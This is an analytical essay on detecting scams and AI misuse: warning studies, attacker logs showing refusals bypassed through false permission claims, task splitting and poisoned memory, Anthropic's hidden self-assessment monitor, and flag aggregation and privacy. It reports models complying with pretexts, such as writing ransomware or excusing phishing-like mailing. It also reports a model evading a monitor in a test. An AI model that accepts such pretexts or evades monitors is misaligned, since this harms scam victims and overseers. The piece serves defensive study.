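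People don't always believe a correct warning. In the third stage of the Korean trial, the group that received predictions gave an average rating of 4.63, not far above "not sure", even though they were explicitly warned that the call was a scam. A real scammer can also argue back. Kim and colleagues describe scammers answering a warning about fake prosecutors with forged court documents. Following their script, the scammers also forbid the listener to discuss the case and discourage having anyone else in the room, which makes a second opinion less likely.

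*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* offers some evidence about how people would respond to scam warnings. In a second study, 45 people used the paper's detector, and 86.7 percent of their responses to a warning were safe actions. People disagreed with the warning in 33 responses, but they still chose a safe action in 22 of those and continued the conversation in seven.

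The study with the detector had no comparison group without warnings, so it's hard to say how much the detector helped. In the earlier study without it, 83 percent of participants already said they would pause and verify a suspicious request. The other 17 percent chose a risky response, though they were about as good at recognizing scams as everyone else. That group was only 17 people, but the result suggests that being able to recognize scams doesn't guarantee a safe response.

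When the detector judged a conversation harmless, participants at least partly agreed 84.8 percent of the time, almost as often as when it judged one a scam. If people trust these verdicts in real life, they could be less careful around a scam the detector misses than they would be without a detector.

False alarms could gradually make people ignore the warnings. Suppose a phone app flags 2 percent of legitimate calls, its owner takes ten calls a day, and one call in 1,000 is a scam. The owner gets a false warning about every five days and a scam call about every hundred days, so roughly 20 false warnings come before the first scam call. None of these experiments measured how people respond to a correct warning after that many false ones.

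If a help desk's system withholds the login code until someone has verified the caller, the employee can't dismiss a correct alarm just because the caller sounds pleasant.

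## What monitoring of live conversations has found

A company that runs an AI model can monitor far more conversations than any experiment includes, and some involve real attackers. Unlike researchers running an experiment, the company doesn't know in advance which ones do. Some of the best evidence about what attackers do comes from the attackers' own computers.

### What attackers typed

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, released in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's security research group, examines logs recovered from attackers' machines. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model went ahead. The researchers found no elaborate tricks in the logs.

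Attackers claimed that they owned the target system, or that they were taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A scorer that rates one message at a time has little basis for judging such a claim, because honest users make the same claims. Reading the rest of the conversation helps only if something in it is inconsistent with the claim.

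In the Talos logs, one user asked for a tool to test how well a home network withstood floods of traffic, and the model wrote it. Later messages mentioned Android TVs, and the user seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then began to object, but it had already provided a working tool. A cumulative scorer would also have been too late to stop that reply, because the clearest evidence came afterward, but it could still have flagged the account before the next request.

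In another case, the contradicting evidence came before the claim. The operator of a bulk email project wanted to send account notices to people who had apparently never signed up, which the model called "phishing-adjacent". The model dropped its objection when the operator replied that the addresses came from his own former users. Some of the address lists carried the names of unrelated companies and games, but the model suggested that these were just internal labels, an excuse the operator hadn't offered. The model accepted the claim despite having the history, so giving a scorer the history doesn't guarantee that it will detect a contradiction.

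The logs also contain a similar case that Talos judged to be legitimate. The user had written out which systems a bug bounty program allowed him to test, which were off limits and how much each kind of flaw paid, and the model cooperated. A provider could check a list like that against the program's own records. In several other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user was an authorized tester or was falsely claiming to be one.

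Attackers also divided their work among several sessions and files. This defeats even a cumulative scorer that starts over with each session, because no session contains the whole task. The clearest example is Hephaestus, an automated attack system with more than a dozen specialized AI agents. Each agent received a narrow task in neutral language and none had the full objective, so even a complete record of one agent's conversation would contain only part of the attack.

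Some attackers put the false permission outside the conversation. One fraud operator wrote into the model's long-term memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every new session started from that premise. A scorer that receives only the messages would have no record of the claim, and one that relies on stored memory could score the conversation as if the claim were true.

Models did refuse some requests. They asked for proof of authorization, declined to run an attack against a live website, and recognized a fake staff form designed to steal passwords. After repeated refusals, one attacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work. If that model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider can monitor the conversation.

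These logs can't show how often any of this happens. Talos could collect only the logs that attackers left behind, and it doesn't say how many requests they contain or how many the models refused. Attackers who got help also kept going, sometimes for thousands of actions, while someone who gave up after one refusal would have left only a few lines. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasizes task splitting in its headline, but Talos gives no counts to show whether splitting was more common than a plain claim of ownership.

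Providers' case collections have a different bias. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only operations that the company caught and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it warns that these are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse.

### A hidden assessment after each reply

Anthropic has long used separate classifiers to monitor live conversations, each for a specific type of harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*). In June 2026 it added a method that uses the model already in the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for the model to reflect on the conversation's safety. The model then outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether the model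 refused, along with a one-sentence reason.

The user sees neither the instruction nor the answer, and neither is added to the conversation, so the model makes each assessment without seeing the earlier ones. A false alarm doesn't bias the next assessment toward suspicion, but the model also can't build on an earlier concern unless it finds the same evidence again.

*难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes an example that Anthropic released. A user asked for a script that encrypts a folder, saying it was for a company security exercise. Claude wrote it, then made further changes the user asked for, which turned the script into ransomware. In the hidden scoring step, Claude classified the conversation as a ransomware violation, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the conversation the highest priority, 10. In this one example, which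 Anthropic chose, the pretext persuaded Claude to write the ransomware but did not stop it from flagging the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those it had marked as high priority. The false-positive rate was 1 percent. The classifier that supplied the labels also makes mistakes, so the true miss rate may not be 22 percent.

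Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 78 percent of those 80, or about 62. Its true recall is then between 62 percent, if it misses the other 20, and 82 percent, if it catches them all. The lower figure seems more likely for well-built pretexts, since a story that deceives one language model will often deceive another.

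The comparison may overstate self-assessment's false-positive rate, because it counts a real attack as a false alarm if the stronger classifier missed it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't found, so some of the apparent false alarms may well be correct.

### Cost and model size

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. While writing a reply, a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache. Self-assessment can reuse this cache, so the model only has to process a short instruction and generate a few tokens, whereas a separate scorer has to process the transcript from the beginning. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), another article on Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that self-assessment adds less than 2 percent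 to the computation. Some separate safety models add nearly a quarter.

Reusing the model also means that the scorer improves whenever the model does. Phoenix reports a test of four model sizes in which recall rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest, with false positives held at 1 percent. The 96 percent can't be compared directly with the 78 percent for Fable 5, because the two figures appear to come from different tests. The rise with size fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability and that more powerful models could do it better. A company that uses a small model to save money therefore also gets a much weaker scorer.

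The model was trained on example assessments that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, wrote based on Anthropic's safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right category, recorded any refusal correctly and gave a priority close to Mythos Preview's. The model probably learned Mythos Preview's systematic errors too. If the stronger classifier in the main test makes the same errors, the 78 percent partly measures how well the model imitates Mythos Preview.

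When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training, recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80 percent. This suggests that the model learned more than a list of known violations. CRA-Net did far worse on unfamiliar attacks, but Claude had already learned a lot about fraud from its general training.

### Can a model that was talked into helping still raise the alarm?

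O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that self-assessment creates a circular dependency. Whatever persuaded the model to help may also persuade it that nothing is wrong, as with any assistant that monitors itself.

The hidden instruction changes the model's task from helping the user to assessing risk, so the model may be less inclined to give the user the benefit of the doubt. This could explain the ransomware example. But changing the task doesn't help if the pretext has deceived the model. In the help-desk chat, an AI agent that mistook the caller for a new employee would probably report that it had helped a new employee.

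Overall recall can hide this weakness, because conversations in which the model has just refused are easy to detect: the model has already recognized the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the model refused in 60 of 100 flagged conversations and helped in 40. If self-assessment caught 78 conversations, including all 60 refusals, it would have caught only 18 of the 40 in which the model helped, or 45 percent. Those 40 matter most to an attacker's intended victims, so recall on them would test O'Shei's objection better than overall recall does.

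A separate monitoring model can still miss harmful actions if it reads the first model's justifications for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that a monitor that received Claude's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted Claude's mistaken explanation that everything was simulated. When the monitor received only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

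Nobody was manipulating Claude in those tests, and a higher flag rate isn't necessarily more accurate. But the result suggests a second scorer could be a practical safeguard if it judged what the user asked for and what the model did without seeing the model's reasons. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that no conversation can change. For example, a help desk could block login codes to any phone number added that day, whatever the caller and the agent had told each other.

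Verified permission can also come from outside the conversation. Phoenix reports that an administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying that a user is authorized to study particular software. Claude then permits work on that software but still flags attacks on other targets. This handles the ownership claims in the Talos logs better than asking the model to guess who is honest, because the user can't write the note.

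### Blocking now or reviewing later

A scorer that can detect 78 percent of harmful conversations may stop a much smaller share of attacks when used to block them live. Phoenix reports that in a test of live blocking, self-assessment cut the attackers' success rate from 79 to 54 percent, which means it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Stopping 78 percent of them would have cut the rate to about 17 percent.

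The article attributes the gap to attackers learning from blocks. An attacker who gets blocked knows that the last message went too far and can try a different one, as the automated attacker did against TurnGate. The test attacks may also have been harder to detect than the conversations used to measure the 78 percent, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from learning.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment mainly for later review. The attacker gets the answer and sees no sign of detection. If Anthropic later closes the account, the attacker learns that something was detected but not which message revealed it.

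Reviewing conversations afterward lets the first harmful replies through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the harm takes. The user who built the traffic-flooding tool kept coming back for repairs, so a review that evening could have cut off much of the help. A review that evening would be too late to stop an impostor from using a login code, so a help desk has to check callers before giving one out, even if some impostors learn from being stopped.

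Companies can use both methods, blocking irreversible actions live and silently reviewing the rest. A live block could also reveal less. For example, if every caller who wants a new number went through the same verification, an impostor would learn nothing from it about what the scorer noticed.

Another advantage of later review is that a company can repeat it after discovering a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that accidentally disabled both blocking and the logging of flagged chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological misuse. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, leaving 62 unexplained. Staff read all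 62, along with 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The review was reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gotten a job with one of its contractors, and a job testing safeguards would have been an excellent pretext for misuse. If staff checked 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no real misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been real misuse at 95 percent confidence. The review also could not have caught misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

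In the investigation of the security tests, Anthropic's first search missed an incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. It filtered them for simple signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched, about 2 percent, more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Filtering first makes a search of that size practical, but the second stage can't recover anything the first one drops. The same approach would be less reliable for finding impostors, because a consistent pretext has no marker as easy to search for as an internet address.

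### Adding up flags across an account

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, most flags are probably false alarms, since misuse is rare. Staff can't read every flag. Phoenix reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends its safety team the accounts that received several serious flags in one day.

The calculation in the table shows why this helps. It compares an honest account that has 20 conversations in a day with an attacker who has five harmful ones, assuming that self-assessment flags 1 percent of harmless conversations and 78 percent of harmful ones, each independently.

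| Flags needed before staff review an account | Honest account reviewed | Attacker reviewed, one account | Attacker reviewed, five accounts with one conversation each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Two | 1.7% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 92.6% | 0% |

Requiring three flags nearly eliminates the false reviews and still catches most attackers who stay on one account. Unless the company can tell which accounts belong together, though, it misses attackers who open a new account for each conversation, because they never collect a second flag (see the last column). Campaigns to copy a model's abilities often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

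The independence assumption also understates how often honest users would be flagged repeatedly. A security teacher, or a novelist writing about a con artist, could trigger the same false alarm many times a day. Large organizations also need a different rule, because a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 100 flags by chance. Staff would have to check the share of conversations flagged, or whether the flags describe the same scheme.

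Counting flags catches people who repeatedly do something recognizably harmful. It works less well when each session looks harmless, as with Hephaestus, because there may be no flags to count. Every rule for combining scores has this limit, whether it combines them across messages or across sessions. To link such sessions, a scorer has to compare their contents. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes one method Anthropic uses, which combines summaries of many interactions to look for large-scale harm such as influence operations. Summaries make this practical, but they can omit the details that would link two sessions.

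Grouping flags has led to some large cases. According to Phoenix, one customer that used Claude through its API accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the American clearinghouse for such cases. In September 2026, Anthropic also shut down a group that used Claude Code to automate romance-and-investment scams on a large scale. Self-assessment clearly catches some operations that individual filters missed, but these operations left many traces, so they provide little evidence about how well it would catch an impostor who needs only one conversation.

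### The privacy cost

Connecting messages across weeks and accounts requires storing them. Self-assessment adds a record to each conversation, with a category, a priority and a written reason. The person it describes can't read or correct it. In a second example in the Phoenix article about hidden assessments, Claude refused a request outright but still gave the conversation a priority of 5. Someone who asks a careless question and accepts the refusal may therefore leave a record that a stranger later reads.

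Users responded angrily to the announcement. One argued that people should decide for themselves what is ethical. Others objected that Claude had helped them cheerfully and then filed a report, which is a fair description of the ransomware example. Silent review is effective partly because attackers don't know when they have been flagged, but the same secrecy keeps honest people from explaining themselves.

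Many businesses have avoided some of this risk by paying for zero retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. But then the provider can't reread last week's messages when today's look suspicious. It could keep only the scores, which reveal less, but it couldn't tell from scores alone that three harmless-looking requests serve one harmful purpose.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an attempt to resolve this conflict. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, looks for misuse spread across many requests from zero-retention customers. The conversation data needed to connect those requests stays in the customer's own cloud, so Anthropic doesn't have to store it.

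This arrangement mainly protects the company that buys the service. An employee who asks Claude about a medical problem at work may care more about her employer reading the conversation than about Anthropic reading it, and her employer now stores the record. The arrangement also seems best suited to cases where the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen account or a dishonest employee. If the customer is running the scam, storing the evidence in the customer's own cloud is less reassuring, and the protection depends largely on which alerts leave that cloud and who can delete the transcripts.

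### Error rates that outsiders can't check

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* recommends much closer study of companies' monitoring systems, but notes that its researchers had no access to them. Outsiders can attack the finished product and count how often they succeed. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo did this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at first and 78.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's safety document for the model gave no equivalent figures. Promptfoo's figures don't measure a monitor's miss rate, because outsiders can't tell which successful attacks the company flagged afterward.

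Anthropic has been more open, publishing a test in which its older model Opus 4.6 tried to complete suspicious tasks without alerting an automated monitor. The model succeeded 18 percent of the time when it could reason at length first. That is a measured miss rate at a threshold the company uses internally, though the test covered deception by the AI rather than by a user with a pretext.

The headline figures for self-assessment still leave out the share of real misuse that every scorer misses. A company could estimate that share by comparing two scorers, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and catching again. Suppose staff confirm that one scorer flagged 100 harmful conversations and another flagged 90, with 78 flagged by both. The first scorer caught 78 of the second one's 90, or 87 percent. If it catches the same share of all harmful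 conversations, there are about 115 in total. The two scorers together found 112, so they missed about three.

That estimate is reliable only if the scorers make unrelated mistakes. If one has learned from the other, or both are language models that accept the same false stories, they will tend to miss the same conversations, and the true number of misses could be many times higher than the estimate. Planted tests avoid this problem. A company could hire people to pose as impostors in live traffic, without telling the reviewers, and count how many get through. It would also have to plant honest customers with unusual but true stories, and publish how many it flagged.
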